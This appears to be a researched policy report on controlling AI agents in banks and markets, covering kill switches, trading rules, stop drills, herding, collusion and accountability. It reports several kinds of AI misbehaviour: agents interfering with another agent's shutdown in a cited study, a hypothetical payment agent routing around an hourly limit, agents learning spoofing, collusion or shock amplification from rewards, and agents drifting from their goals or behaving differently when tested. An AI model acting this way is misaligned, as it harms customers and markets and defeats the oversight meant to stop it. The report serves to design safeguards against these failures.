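Probably the most useful lesson for a bank with AI agents is that staff who don't yet know the cause of a fault should stop the activity before they change anything, because even a sensible repair can spread the fault if the diagnosis is wrong. Unread messages and unenforced limits are just as dangerous with agents.

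Knight's software made nearly 1,500 trades a second, far faster than most agents could act, so a bank will often have more time to stop one. But Knight's faulty function did the same thing over and over, and staff could have stopped it by disconnecting the servers. An agent that loses one route may look for another, as the payment agent did when it met the hourly limit. An agent's effects can also be more varied than the unwanted shares Knight had to get rid of. A bank may have to trace payments, e-mails and altered customer files across a dozen systems.

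### What the trading rules already require

In the European Union, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they use. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm, trader, desk or client behind each order. Compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be able at all times to reach someone who does. Firms must also be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, which could be difficult if the algorithm has only partly built a hedge.

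The regulation also requires controls on orders before they leave the firm, including limits on price, value and volume. Another control disables the system once a strategy has repeated a set number of times, and a designated member of staff must switch it back on. This control would suit agents well because it doesn't depend on anybody noticing a fault.

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to a market, whether a person or a program creates the order. Their systems must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits and orders that look erroneous or duplicated. The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. The rule doesn't explicitly require a kill switch. It was already in force when Knight failed, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule, so having a rule doesn't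 guarantee that a firm's limits are connected to the systems that send its orders.

Both sets of rules are about trading, and most of what banks' agents do is something else.

| What the agent does | Do these trading rules apply? |
|---|---|
| Sends share orders to an exchange by itself | Yes, in both places |
| Proposes orders that a trader reviews and sends | The US limits apply to the order; the EU rules on algorithms probably don't |
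| Rewrites the code of a trading system | The EU rules require tests of the changed algorithm, but neither requires a kill function for the coding agent |
| Pays suppliers, settles complaints or edits customer files | No |

The gap for coding agents matters because Knight's losses began with an installation error. A coding agent that updated only seven of eight servers could cause the same losses without placing a trade. General rules on keeping services running still cover such work, but they don't set out a kill function and pre-trade limits in this detail. A supervisor could still ask firms to apply the same ideas. For payments, the equivalent would be the ability to hold all of an agent's unsettled payments, identify which agent made each payment, and block payments above a set total.

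### Bailey's call for points of intervention

On 30 September 2026, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, published an article on how society can keep control of the most advanced AI. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see 'sharper correction', Bank of England warns* reports that he wanted "credible points of intervention" before any formal regulation. This is broader than the "kill switch" in the headline of Popowicz (2026), *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*.

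Bank of England governor Bailey worries that, without effective intervention, models that improve themselves will come to resemble a closed loop in which the model increasingly governs itself (Ingham, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, 2026). He proposes rigorous testing before and after deployment to make sure that intervention is "both possible and effective". He expects models to behave unexpectedly, sees this as a reason to test them, and wants regulators to learn from incidents and near misses (The National, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*, 2026). He accepts that formal regulation may follow, but does not think it is the right place to start.

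Bailey is writing about frontier models and society as a whole, so his proposal doesn't settle what a bank should install. His emphasis on effectiveness is still right for a bank, which can only assume that an untested switch will work. Putting testing ahead of regulation is more debatable, because the EU already requires trading firms to have a kill function, and requiring one for payment agents wouldn't mean waiting for a complete theory of AI.

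In the same month, the UK government rejected a "kill switch" amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to TechRadar, the government argued that Britain can't simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop people building or misusing them elsewhere. That is a reasonable objection to a national switch, but it barely applies to a bank's control over its own payment system.

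A bank's stop switch can also fail, most obviously if the agent can reach it. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, a September study by Amelie Knecht and colleagues, tested whether agents would interfere with another agent's shutdown. Financial Express reports that, across 17 models, they did so in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. These controlled tests don't establish that agents would resist a shutdown at work, but they are a good reason not to pass the stop command through another agent. An AI monitor may recommend a stop, but the login system should carry it out, and no agent should have permission to change that system's settings.

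Cutting the power is not a dependable way to stop an agent. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that American officials have no quick, lawful way to cut an AI system's electricity. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. A bank that rents a model from a supplier usually doesn't control the data centre, but it does control access to its own accounts.

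Stopping the agent in time is harder. The payment agent could send 120 payments in two minutes by the instant route, so even a switch that worked perfectly would stop none of them if it were used after three minutes. Members of the Bank of England's consortium discussed how agents may leave too little time for the usual escalation steps. The stop therefore has to be automatic for fast and irreversible actions. For example, a limit could close the instant route after ten payments until a person reopens it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that refineries and chemical plants already use systems that halt a process when they detect dangerous conditions.

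The bank also needs people who can do the agent's work. The four overseers in the approval example had time to check only 400 of the day's 20,000 payments, and they could probably make no more than that by hand. The bank should decide in advance which payments they will make, perhaps wages and rent, and keep a simple program ready for the routine ones. Without such a plan, managers will be reluctant to use the switch.

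### Rehearsing a stop

The Financial Stability Board's June draft recommends including AI-related cyber and technology risks in firms' tests and exercises. For agents, a useful drill starts in the middle of a realistic task, with sub-agents running and payments at every stage of processing. It should happen at an inconvenient time, such as a Friday evening when the most experienced overseer is away. The bank can run most drills on copies of its systems, but it should also occasionally stop a live agent with small limits, because copies rarely include every connection.

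The time taken to stop an agent runs from the stop order to the agent's last effect on any system. Suppose the overseer orders the stop at 2:06 pm and the dashboard shows the agent as stopped at 2:07, but a sub-agent sends its last request at 2:19 and a scheduled payment leaves at 2:31. The stop took 25 minutes, although a report based on the dashboard would give one minute.

The bank should also measure how long staff take to work out the status of every payment, how many payments they make twice or miss, and how much of the work they can keep going by hand. Each drill should include one hidden problem, such as a login missing from the inventory or a suggested repair that would make things worse. Knight's staff might have left the seven good servers alone if they had practised on a fault whose apparent cause was not the real one.

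A switch that has worked in ten drills in a row could still fail about one time in four, by the same calculation as for test runs. Software can test the technical part every night by starting a dummy agent, withdrawing its login and checking that its next payment fails. After 300 nights without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to about 1%, but this covers only that mechanism, not the overseer's decision to use it.

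Staff can practise the manual work separately by handling one morning's payments each month without the agent. If the four overseers' combined pace that morning works out to only 250 payments a day, the bank has to shorten its list of urgent payments or train more people.

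## When many firms' agents act in the same market

A bank with low limits and a well-rehearsed stop switch can control its own agents, but it can't see or stop its competitors' agents. Each agent's trades change the prices that the others respond to, so agents can together deepen a crash or keep customers' costs high even if each one stays within its authority. This can happen through herding, a sudden loss of liquidity (other traders' readiness to buy and sell), or manipulation that agents discover by trial and error. It can also happen through tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices in their own favour without agreeing to.

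### Twenty funds with the same trigger

Suppose 20 funds hold the same shares, and each has an agent that is allowed to sell $0.5 billion of them once the price has fallen 2% since the morning. Each sale lowers the price by 0.25 percentage points. If bad news lowers the price by 2% and all 20 agents sell, their sales lower it by another 5 points (20 × 0.25), for a total fall of 7%.

Now suppose the funds have set their triggers half a percentage point apart, at 2%, 2.5%, 3% and so on up to 11.5%. The first agent sells, which deepens the fall to 2.25%. The next trigger is at 2.5%, so no other agent sells. The funds sell $0.5 billion of shares instead of $10 billion.

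The spacing works only because it is wider than the amount a single sale moves the price. If the triggers are a quarter of a point apart, each sale sets off the next until all 20 funds have sold. Even half-point spacing gives much less protection when the first shock is large, because a large shock sets off several agents at once.

| Fall caused by the news | Final fall, all triggers at 2% | Final fall, triggers half a point apart | Final fall, triggers a quarter-point apart |
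|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 2.25% | 7% |
| 4% | 9% | 6.25% | 9% |
| 6% | 11% | 10.25% | 11% |

A fund that tests only its own agent would not discover the danger that many funds' agents will sell at once. Suppose 20 funds each have an agent that sells in 20% of test scenarios. On average, four agents will sell in each scenario, whether they decide independently or all respond the same way. If they decide independently, ten or more will sell together in only about one scenario in 400. If they all respond the same way, all 20 will sell together in one scenario in five. Only somebody who can compare the funds' results scenario by scenario will see the difference.

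The example leaves out buyers. If ten other funds each buy $0.5 billion once the fall passes 3%, and each purchase raises the price by 0.25 points, the fall ends at 4.5%. The example also leaves out borrowing. As the price drops, a fund's lenders ask for more collateral, which can force the fund to sell more. In real markets, the effect of a sale on the price also varies, and funds change their triggers. The 7% is therefore not a forecast of how far a real market would fall.

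Funds have a reason to lower their triggers so that they sell before their competitors. If all the funds have the same trigger, the first sells at 2% below the morning price and the last at 6.75% below. On $0.5 billion, the last fund loses about $24 million more than the first. A fund that fears selling last might lower its trigger to 1.9%, and a competitor might then choose 1.8%. Triggers that began far apart could end up close together, and a smaller shock would set them off.

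In *AI financial crises* (2024), Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann focus on a similar incentive. When a shock hits, each institution has to decide whether to stay in the market or run, and those that run first lose least. AI could make that decision almost at once, so Danielsson and Uthemann expect a crisis that once took days or weeks to take minutes or hours. The same speed can help in a mild shock, because agents that judge it harmless will hold or even buy. On this view, AI would make markets calmer most of the time but crises more violent, so a supervisor could easily mistake a run of quiet months for evidence that the agents are safe. The argument is based on incentives, though, and nobody has yet observed a crisis in which AI agents made these decisions.

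### When buyers step back

Market makers are firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, and earn the difference between the two prices. Suppose ten of them are each willing to buy $100 million of shares near the current price. Together they can absorb one fund's sale of $500 million. Each firm's agent follows a sensible rule to stop trading when the price moves sharply, since a market maker that keeps buying in a crash can go bankrupt. If six of them stop, only $400 million of buying is left. The next sale uses all of it, the price drops further and the remaining four reach their own limits.

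For the 20 funds, this can undo the benefit of spacing out their triggers. If each sale now lowers the price by 0.5 points instead of 0.25, it pushes the price down to the next trigger. All 20 agents then sell, one after another, and the fall grows from 2% to 12%.

Programs far simpler than AI agents did something like this in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the two main US market regulators describe how a mutual fund's program set out to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed only to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought some of the futures and then traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. As other firms' systems paused, buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's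 level. A five-second pause on the futures exchange stopped the fall there, and the price recovered.

Economists still disagree about how much of the fall was due to that one program. But the program was authorized to sell and the market makers were allowed to stop quoting, so none of them had to break a rule. An AI agent in the program's place might have slowed down after noticing that its own sales were moving the price, or sped up after concluding that everyone else was about to sell.

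### Collusion without a message

Collusion is harder to notice than a crash because it can cost customers a little on every trade for years. Suppose customers buy a million shares a day from two dealers, whose agents each charge a margin of 4 cents a share. They split the business, so each earns $20,000 a day. One agent then cuts its margin to 3 cents, wins every customer and earns $30,000 that day. The next day the other agent matches the cut, and both earn $15,000 a day from then on. The first agent gained $10,000 once but now loses $5,000 a day, so the gain is gone after two days. If both agents learn from their profits, they will learn not to cut their margins.

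With 20 dealers, the 4 cents is much harder to sustain. Each dealer earns only $2,000 a day at 4 cents, and one that cuts to 3 cents gains $28,000 on the first day. If the others then match it, it loses $500 a day, so it takes 56 days to lose what it gained. The worry is therefore greatest in markets with few dealers, such as those for rarely traded bonds. Fast agents make the problem worse, because a dealer that cuts its price has almost no time to profit if rivals match it within a second.

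In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether trading agents would learn this without communicating. They simulated a market in which a few traders have private information about an asset's value, while others trade at random. The informed traders used a simple learning method that keeps a score of how profitable each action has been in each situation. Although nobody told them to cooperate, they learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, and so kept more of the profit from their information.

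They reached this result in two ways. In some markets, the agents learned to retaliate. When the price moved in a way that suggested a rival had traded too aggressively, they traded aggressively themselves for a while, which made the rival's aggressive trading unprofitable. In markets with more random trading, the agents all became too cautious because they learned in the same way. When an aggressive trade happened to lose money, an agent gave it a low score, stopped trying it and never found out that it was profitable on average. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this second route "artificial stupidity". Both routes harm customers in much the same way, but a search for secret messages or signs of intent would find nothing.

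Using varied models would probably weaken the shared mistake, since an agent that learned differently might discover the profitable trade and keep making it. It would do less to prevent retaliation, because very different agents can all learn that a price cut brings a price war. Both results may not hold in real markets, because the simulated agents had a great many rounds in a market that stayed the same, while a real market changes constantly and new competitors can enter it. A firm could, however, do the long training in a simulator and then use the agent, with the behavior it learned, in the live market.

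Language models may not need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The agents received past prices and sales, and kept notes on their plans. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small, seemingly innocent changes to the instructions substantially changed how high prices went, partly because of the agents' concern about starting a price war.

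These were sellers of ordinary goods in a market with very few competitors, and GPT-4 is now old, so we can't infer much about today's securities markets from the size of the effect. The effect of wording is more useful to a supervisor, because a dealer might write "protect long-run profits" into its agent's instructions with no thought of collusion. A supervisor that finds margins rising after several dealers introduce agents should ask for the agents' instructions and a test of what each agent does when a rival cuts its price.

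### Manipulation nobody programmed

Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. Suppose an agent has to sell 100,000 shares at around $50. During training, it happens to have a large buy order waiting just below the market price. Other traders take the order as a sign of demand, and the price rises by 3 cents. The agent sells its shares, cancels the buy order and earns $3,000 more than usual. If it gets a reward for a good selling price and no penalty for cancelling orders, it will learn to repeat this. Nobody has to tell it what spoofing is. A sub-goal such as "improve the price before selling" would look harmless in its plan.

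An agent can also learn to make a crash worse. In his speech *Monsters in the deep*, Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) at the time, examined how trading firms' AI models could threaten financial stability. According to Regulation Tomorrow's (2024) summary, one of his concerns was that neural networks "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock".

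The 20 funds are an easy target for this. Suppose the price has fallen by 1.75%, and another agent borrows $0.5 billion of the shares and sells them. Its sale takes the fall to 2%, which sets off all 20 triggers, and the price ends 7% down. The agent then buys the shares back and makes up to about $26 million, less whatever its own purchases add to the price. It can do this without knowing that the triggers exist, as long as it has found that selling at such moments is unusually profitable.

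A control at the agent's own firm might block the false buy order, because that firm can see the order, the cancellation and the profit together. It would probably allow the $0.5 billion sale, because the 20 triggers belong to other firms. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes four layers of control for this kind of problem. Software beside each model would enforce limits within milliseconds. Each firm would combine data from its own models and enforce its policies. Agents run by the regulator would look for collusive or destabilising patterns in anonymised data from many firms. Independent auditors would check the other three layers.

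The paper illustrates the design with a case study of spoofing that emerges among trading agents, and concludes that the layers can quarantine the harmful behaviour in real time. The case study supports the design more than it supports any claim about how common such behaviour is. A single case chosen to illustrate a framework can't show how well the controls would cope with agents that learn to avoid them, or with a faster and messier market. Honest market makers also cancel most of their orders, so a monitor could mistake them for spoofers, and blocking too many of them would reduce the liquidity it is meant to protect. The third layer is still the most valuable part of the proposal, because it does a job for which no single firm has the data.

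### Whether language models follow the herd

Agents can herd because they copy one another or because they react in the same way to the same news. The 20 funds' agents never looked at each other's trades.

The evidence on copying is fairly encouraging. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave language models the kind of task economists have long used to study herding in people. Each participant gets some private information about an asset and can see what earlier participants did. The models relied mostly on their own information and followed the crowd less than people do. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. But when the models were explicitly guided to maximise profit, as a fund's instructions are likely to do, they could be led to herd whenever copying was the best choice.

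The experiment is less reassuring about common reactions, because it gave each participant separate information. If 20 funds send the same news story to the same model, all 20 may get the same view of it. They could then all rush to sell even if none of them was following the others.

Central banks have started to study both possibilities together. *Project Logos* (2026) places language-model agents in a simulated financial market as portfolio managers. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, runs the project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, and listed it as ongoing in June. The project's aims include comparing these agents with simple rule-based ones, finding what makes their behaviour correlated, and testing ways to change it. The comparison is important because if rule-based agents cause just as deep a fall in the same market,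 the problem is the market's design or the triggers, and a better language model won't fix it.

The project could also test whether AI trading can make markets more stable. A market needs some traders to buy when others sell, and agents with different time horizons, data and goals might do so more reliably than people who panic. A pension fund's agent with a 30-year goal has little reason to react to one afternoon's losses, and its purchases would help cut the 7% fall to 4.5%. But it could buy only if it had spare cash and the fund's risk rules allowed it to buy in a falling market.

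### How the Bank of England's view has changed

In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England did not yet see a systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He said possible future risks included herding and stronger links between important areas such as trading in gilts (UK government bonds). The committee later criticised the Bank for waiting to see what happened, a description Breeden (2026) rejected in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the Bank was already running scenarios and simulations, and that its work with other countries on AI trading would focus on herding.

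In her June speech, Breeden says that agents that respond alike to the same prompt could amplify volatility in a crisis, and she expects this herding to be worse if their objectives have drifted from the original goals or from public policy. In the example of the 20 funds, suppose each agent was meant to protect savers over ten years, but months of quarterly scores have taught it to avoid any loss this week. All 20 might then lower their triggers without anyone at the funds deciding it. A firm could detect this by asking its agent each month what it would do after a 2% fall and comparing the answers.

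Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents* (Bank of England, *Speeches*, 2026), a speech to a quantitative finance workshop. He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Kitco (2024) reported that he had already said in his earlier speech that agents might collude illegally in ways that people would struggle to detect.

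Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) treated interaction between agents as a current problem. It found that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics", and warned that common technologies and providers were deepening the connections between financial firms. The best known of these incidents, the attack on Hugging Face, is better evidence about agents that cooperate than about agents that herd, because traders' agents normally have no shared message board.

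The report's most relevant market evidence comes from hedge funds, not AI agents. Many hedge funds use borrowed money to follow similar strategies in government bonds across several countries. Market intelligence suggests that some of them contributed to the recent rise in French bond yields by cutting their positions. The effect on other markets was limited, and trading in gilts still worked well. So herding already happens with people in charge, and a market with enough willing buyers can withstand some of it. AI agents would add to herding mainly by making more funds react alike, or faster.

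According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's warning covers payments and investment services as well as trading. Suppose 200,000 customers of one bank each have a personal agent with permission to move their $10,000 in savings to a safer or better-paying account. If a worrying headline leads all the agents to move the money, $2 billion leaves within the hour. The bank may then be in serious trouble, even though each agent has served its owner well.

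Agents with that much authority still seem to be uncommon. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a survey, published in October 2026 by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents. Most used them to support decisions that people make and carry out. Human involvement slows herding but doesn't rule it out. If traders at 20 funds ask the same model whether to sell and all follow its advice, the price ends up about where it would if agents had made the trades themselves.

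### Mapping what firms share

Encouraging firms to use different models is the obvious remedy for common reactions, but the number of models is a poor measure of how differently agents will react. Suppose 12 of the 20 funds use provider A's model and sell after a 2% fall, which takes the fall to 5%. The other eight use provider B's model. If their agents sell at 6%, the fall stops at 5%. If they sell at 4.5%, it reaches 7%, just as it would have with a single provider. Two providers may also have trained their models on much the same text, which could make their agents react alike. Funds that use the same model may give it opposite goals.

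A supervisor therefore needs a map of everything that could make agents act together.

| What firms share | How it could produce common behaviour |
|---|---|
| A model version | The same reading of the same news, and a sudden change for everyone after an update |
| A news or data feed | One false report reaches every agent at once |
| Risk software | Many firms reach the same limit in the same minute |
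| Access to a provider's servers | An outage stops many market makers at the same time |

The last row also covers deliberate shutdowns. If a provider or a government switched off a model after an incident, every market maker that relied on it would stop quoting at the same time, perhaps on a day when traders most needed their quotes. Kurshan and colleagues note that the financial industry's reliance on a small set of vendors exposes both firms' and regulators' models to attack. A supervisor that monitors the market with the same model most traders use may also miss the same things they do.

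Once it has the map, a supervisor should test how the agents react. It can send each firm the same 100 scenarios, ask what its agent would do in each, and count how many agents would sell at the same time. This costs little and identifies agents that react alike even if they use different models. If 15 of 20 agents sell in the same scenario, the supervisor can look up what those 15 have in common.

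Forcing firms to vary their models has drawbacks. Some would have to use a weaker model, which could make more mistakes, and a small firm can't afford to run and test three models. Supervisors could start with the firms whose combined sales would move the market most.

### Stress tests and public objectives

A shared questionnaire captures only the agents' first reaction. Testing their later reactions requires putting them in one market and letting them respond to each other's trades. Regulation Tomorrow lists tests in such "multi-agent sandbox environments" among Hall's proposals from 2024. The Bank has also run multi-round exercises in which firms learn what the others have done and then decide again. Breeden wants AI to transform this work, possibly with a "digital twin" of the financial system, a detailed simulation of how its participants interact.

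Firms will hesitate to hand over agents that contain their trading strategies, so a supervisor could let each firm run its agent on the firm's own machines and send only orders to the simulated market. If the test assumes that plenty of investors buy after a 3% fall, almost any set of agents will look safe, so the supervisor should repeat the test without those buyers. It should also compare the agents' simulated trades with their real trades on the last few bad days in the market, in case they recognised the test and behaved differently.

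Hall also proposed constraining trading algorithms with risk and stop-loss limits. A stop-loss limit makes a trader sell once its losses reach a set size. This protects the firm, but it is the kind of trigger that turned a 2% fall into a 7% one. A limit on the size of positions is safer for the market. If each fund could sell only $0.25 billion, and each sale moved the price half as much, the price would fall 4.5% in total after the same 20 triggers.

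Breeden raises the possibility of building public policy objectives into agents. An agent might have to weigh the effect of its trades on a falling market. One fund can't sensibly do this alone. If its agent waits while the other 19 sell, the fund could lose about $24 million more than the first fund to sell, and its investors would have good reason to complain. The objective is unlikely to work unless it binds every large fund.

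A vague aim such as "support market stability" is also hard to enforce, and agents have drifted from much clearer goals. A rule that large sales must take at least an hour once the market has fallen 2% would be easier to check and would give buyers time to arrive. But it would stop a fund that urgently needs cash to repay its customers from selling quickly, so it would need exceptions. In a crisis, many funds would probably claim one.

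### Pausing the whole market

Breeden also asks whether markets need guardrails that limit or halt trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Share markets already have circuit breakers for large falls. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index pauses trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall pauses it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The first pause would come too late for the 20 funds, because the fall reaches 7% only after the last one has sold.

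A lower threshold would pause trading sooner without necessarily changing the result. If trading pauses after a 4% fall, eight funds have sold and 12 orders are waiting. If nothing changes during the pause, those 12 funds will sell when trading resumes and take the fall to 7% anyway. If people at six of them cancel their sales during the pause, the fall ends at 5.5%. A pause is therefore useful only if somebody is available to reconsider the orders, or if it brings in new buyers. Firms should decide in advance who will review their agents' waiting orders, since 15 minutes is very little time to find that person.

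Experience with circuit breakers is mixed. The five-second pause in 2010 was enough to end the fall in futures, and American share trading resumed in an orderly way after four market-wide pauses in March 2020. China's new system did much worse in January 2016. It paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the system that evening. Many observers thought that traders had rushed to sell before the pause could trap them. AI agents would also be good at anticipating a known threshold, and an agent that profits from falling prices might learn to push the market towards it.

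A more selective circuit breaker could slow only the orders from AI agents, or only those from agents that share a model. Each order would need a reliable label identifying its source. The breaker would also slow buy orders from those agents, so it could deepen the fall it was meant to end.

Circuit breakers work best where most trading passes through a few exchanges. Government bonds mostly trade directly between dealers and their customers, so no single operator can halt that market. The hedge funds that worry the Bank of England are active there. For those bonds, supervisors have to rely more on limits to borrowing and position size, because these are already in place when the selling begins.

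## Who is answerable, and whether existing rules are enough

Limits on borrowing and position size, like other controls on agents, depend on someone being answerable when an agent breaks them. Financial law already puts most of that responsibility on the firm that uses the agent. People disagree about whether this is enough when the firm can't inspect the model and the agent's behaviour may have changed since the firm approved it.

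### One unauthorised trade

Suppose a bank manages $400,000 of savings for a retired teacher. Her agreement lets the bank's AI agent trade without asking her, but the agent may put no more than 5% of the money, or $20,000, into any one company. The agent adopts the sub-goal of improving her return before the quarterly report and buys $100,000 of shares in one drug company. The shares fall 30% and she loses $30,000. The largest position allowed would have lost $6,000, so the breach cost her $24,000.

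Several parties helped this happen. The model's developer had released a new version that follows long instructions less reliably. The software vendor that built the agent switched to that version without telling the bank. The vendor's software also dropped the 5% rule when summarising the agent's record. The bank had written the rule into the agent's instructions but never connected it to the system that sends orders. The executive in charge of the service approved the agent in March and never asked what would lead to another review. An overseer received an alert about the purchase and closed it after 20 seconds.

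The teacher's claim is against the bank, which took her money and agreed to the limit. She consented to automatic trading within the mandate, and this trade was outside it. The Financial Stability Board's June draft lists "contestability" as a form of human oversight, meaning that customers have a way to appeal against an AI system's output. Its example is a refused loan, which the customer knows about. The teacher may not read her statement until January, so the bank should look for such losses and repay them without waiting for complaints.

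The bank can try to recover the $24,000 from the vendor. The Financial Stability Board draft suggests warranties and indemnities for cases where a supplier discloses too little about its AI. But an indemnity would only shift the loss to the vendor, and a supervisor will still ask why nothing in the bank's own software blocked the order.

| Party | What a financial supervisor can demand | Where its powers usually end |
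|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Information, if the law treats it as a critical supplier; otherwise only what the bank's contract obtains | It can't order the developer to retrain a model |
| Software vendor | Records and audits through the bank's contract, and in some countries direct inspection | The vendor usually has no financial licence to lose |
| Bank | Every record of the trade, repairs, compensation, a halt to the service | It can't get from the bank what the vendor never supplied |
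| Accountable executive | An account of the steps taken to prevent the breach | In the UK, it has to prove that those steps fell short |
| Overseer | An interview and the record of the closed alert | Punishing the overseer doesn't change the workload |
| Customer | Her evidence, if she chooses to give it | An ombudsman or a court normally decides her claim |

The overseer is the easiest person to blame, because the log contains their name and a time. If the bank sends each overseer 300 alerts a day and a person can review carefully for five hours, each alert gets one minute at best. A supervisor should check how much time the overseer had for each alert before deciding that the overseer was careless.

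Whether the executive is answerable depends heavily on the country. Under the UK's senior managers regime, banks must make named executives responsible for particular parts of the business. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those parts, the regulator can act against the executive responsible, but only if it shows that he or she didn't take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that job.

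British regulators have already applied this thinking to a failure that involved a supplier. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a faulty new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its IT supplier properly. An executive who accepted the vendor's word that the teacher's agent was safe would have reason to worry about that case.

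### How far a supervisor can reach beyond the bank

Supervisors usually reach a vendor or developer through its contract with the bank. The draft recommends contracts that give the bank rights to information, access and audit, and a way to end the arrangement. Several banks can share the cost of one audit. If a bank still can't get enough information, the draft recommends compensating controls as a second-best option, such as more testing or limiting the supplier's AI to low-risk work.

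GFMA (2026), a global association of banks and other capital-market firms, told the FSB in July that this relies too heavily on contracts. Banks may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from AI providers, and may be unable to replace one model with another. GFMA also says that providers build their own safety controls and logs, which don't transfer to a competitor's model, so a bank that uses several providers has to build separate monitoring for each.

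The FSB draft recognises part of this problem. The model and system cards that developers publish describe a model's abilities and limits, but they are generally not written for finance and may not explain how to connect a model safely to a bank's systems. For the teacher's bank, a card might show how well the model follows instructions on average, but it wouldn't show that the vendor's summaries leave out the 5% rule.

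Some supervisors can oversee suppliers directly. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten financial stability. Regulators can then set rules for the supplier's services to the financial sector and demand information from it. The European Union has a similar arrangement under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The first EU list of critical technology providers, from November 2025, has 19 companies. It includes the big cloud companies but no company whose main business is developing AI models, though a cloud company on the list may sell access to such models.

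The European supervisors mostly issue recommendations, even to a listed provider. They can penalise one that withholds information, and national authorities can make banks stop using the service as a last resort. In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act lets regulators examine certain services an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. Congress passed it in 1962 with bookkeeping and cheque sorting in mind. It might well cover the vendor that runs the teacher's agent, but it is a much less natural fit for a developer that sells the same model to millions of customers.

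A financial supervisor's strongest power over a model developer is usually its ability to restrict how banks use the model. This works if the supervisor knows about a fault in the model and the banks have an alternative. If 40 banks depend on the same model, ordering them all to stop using it could do more harm than the fault. GFMA argues, and I think rightly, that regulators should treat such dependence as a risk to the whole system because no single bank can manage it.

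### The FSB's practices and what changed on agents

The FSB's guidance is international but has no legal force, and following it doesn't excuse a breach of local rules. Four of its 12 practices cover governance of the whole firm, six cover particular uses of AI, and the last two cover cyber risk and outside suppliers. The FSB calls the practices a "menu" on its consultation page.

Non-binding guidance can still affect what a supervisor expects. The law firm Skadden thinks the practices are likely to influence supervision in many countries. After the teacher's trade, a supervisor could ask why the bank had no hard limit even though the FSB recommends boundaries on agents, and use its ordinary powers if the answer was poor.

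Orrick (2026), another law firm, notes that the FSB didn't develop its 12 practices to address the risks of frontier AI models, although some of the practices would help. Banks' agents often run on such models, so a bank can follow all 12 and still know little about how its supplier tested the model for loss of control.

Between June and October, the FSB strengthened its text on agents. According to CNA, it said it did so because of comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. The additions on approval triggers and closer oversight of higher-risk uses make the guidance more specific but do not change its legal status.

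The best-known deletion was the advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", which was a single line at the end of a list in the draft. The advice had some practical value, since banks already know how to give new staff limited access and remove it when they leave. The FSB replaced it with a warning that agents don't reason like humans, which is the flaw in the comparison. For example, a human adviser would probably not need a rule against putting a quarter of a pensioner's savings into one drug company.

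Comparing an agent to an employee is also unhelpful on responsibility. Employees may behave better to avoid losing their job or paying a fine, but an agent has no salary or career, so a firm that "disciplines" one has only changed some software. The label wouldn't have freed the bank from responsibility, because employers generally answer for their employees' mistakes at work. But it could have encouraged a bank to write "agent error" in an incident report and stop there. That would contradict the draft's statement elsewhere that firms and individuals keep "ultimate accountability" even when machines do most of the monitoring.

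The IIF, an association of financial firms, proposed different wording, asking the FSB to rename the practice on human oversight "human accountability and effective oversight". The distinction is useful because a person can answer for an agent without watching each of its actions. But it would be a bad outcome if a bank used it to name an executive as accountable without giving that executive a way to see what the agent was doing.

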